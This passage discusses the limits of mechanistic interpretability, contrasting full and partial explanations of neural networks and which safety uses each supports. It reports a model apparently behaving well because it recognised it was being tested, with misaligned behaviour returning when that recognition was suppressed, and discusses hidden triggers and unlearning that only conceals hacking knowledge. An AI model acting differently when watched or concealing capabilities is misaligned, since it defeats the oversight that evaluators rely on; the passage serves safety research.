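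On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed at full understanding, now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes.

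Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. This definition covers both programmes, since researchers in the ambitious programme aim for that kind of prediction, while those in the pragmatic programme are satisfied with achieving another practical goal.

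### From 432 weights to billions

If researchers can't explain a network with 432 weights, explaining one with billions may seem hopeless. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a sceptical essay in AI Frontiers, suggests that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. But Gao's sparse models had smaller circuits when they were wider, perhaps because each neuron represented fewer features.

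Training data could also make the parts of a large model easier to label than those of the 432-weight network. A language model learns from text about cars, cities and people, so many of its neurons may correspond to things that already have names. Nothing in everyday life corresponds to the largest number in a list excluding the number two places back. Easier labelling wouldn't make the computation that connects the parts any easier to follow.

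Cammarata's image classifiers are some evidence against crowding as the main problem. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small versions had broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several. But the one-layer transformer, with its millions of helpful connections, shows that rich training data alone doesn't guarantee a short description.

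ARC's prerequisite argument is persuasive about the goal, since anyone who fully understood a language model would know how it finds the second-largest number in a list. The argument is weaker as a research plan, because the language model may use a different method from the small recurrent network. The language model can compare all the numbers at once through attention, while the recurrent network has to carry everything forward in 16 values.

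Success on small networks is not a safe guide to large models either. The best explanations of networks trained on modular addition relied on a known task, a complete list of inputs and weeks of work by people who could try one idea after another. Smith and colleagues suspect that large models combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that interpretability has made progress only on the legible part. A network trained on one clean task might have far fewer of those rules.

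The failure to completely explain a network with 432 weights is therefore best read as evidence about methods. If a method can't completely explain a network that fits on a page, there is no good reason to trust it to do so for a large model. The failure is much weaker evidence about methods that aim for a partial explanation.

### Which uses need full understanding?

A partial explanation is often enough to find a fault that someone already suspects. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The testers suspected that the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. They did not need to know how the rest of the model worked. Smith and colleagues,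 who use this as their main example, note that the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it created the problem. They think this is unlikely, and a further experiment could check it.

Ruling out a rare behaviour is much harder. A simplified network can match the original on average and still miss the behaviour entirely. In the one-layer transformer, the extra loss of 0.01 nats per token could come from every prediction getting slightly worse, or from one prediction in 1,000 getting 10 nats worse while the rest stayed the same. An increase of 10 nats makes the right token about 22,000 times less probable.

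Turner and colleagues discarded connections that seemed to do nothing, judging by their effects on about 537 million tokens of text. A connection that mattered only after a phrase absent from that text would look useless, so they would remove it along with the true interference. This is harmless for predicting ordinary text, but it would remove the evidence that someone looking for a hidden trigger needs.

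To rule out such a trigger, a researcher would have to account for every part of the model that could respond to one. The ambitious programme and ARC's estimates are meant to do this. But in remarks quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexity to give robust guarantees. He told 80,000 Hours that he would prefer a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

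Understanding only part of a model can still be enough to show that a claim about its safety is false. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and individual neurons helped to show how. A few neurons can be enough to show that the knowledge is still there, but confirming its removal would require checking everywhere the model could have kept it.
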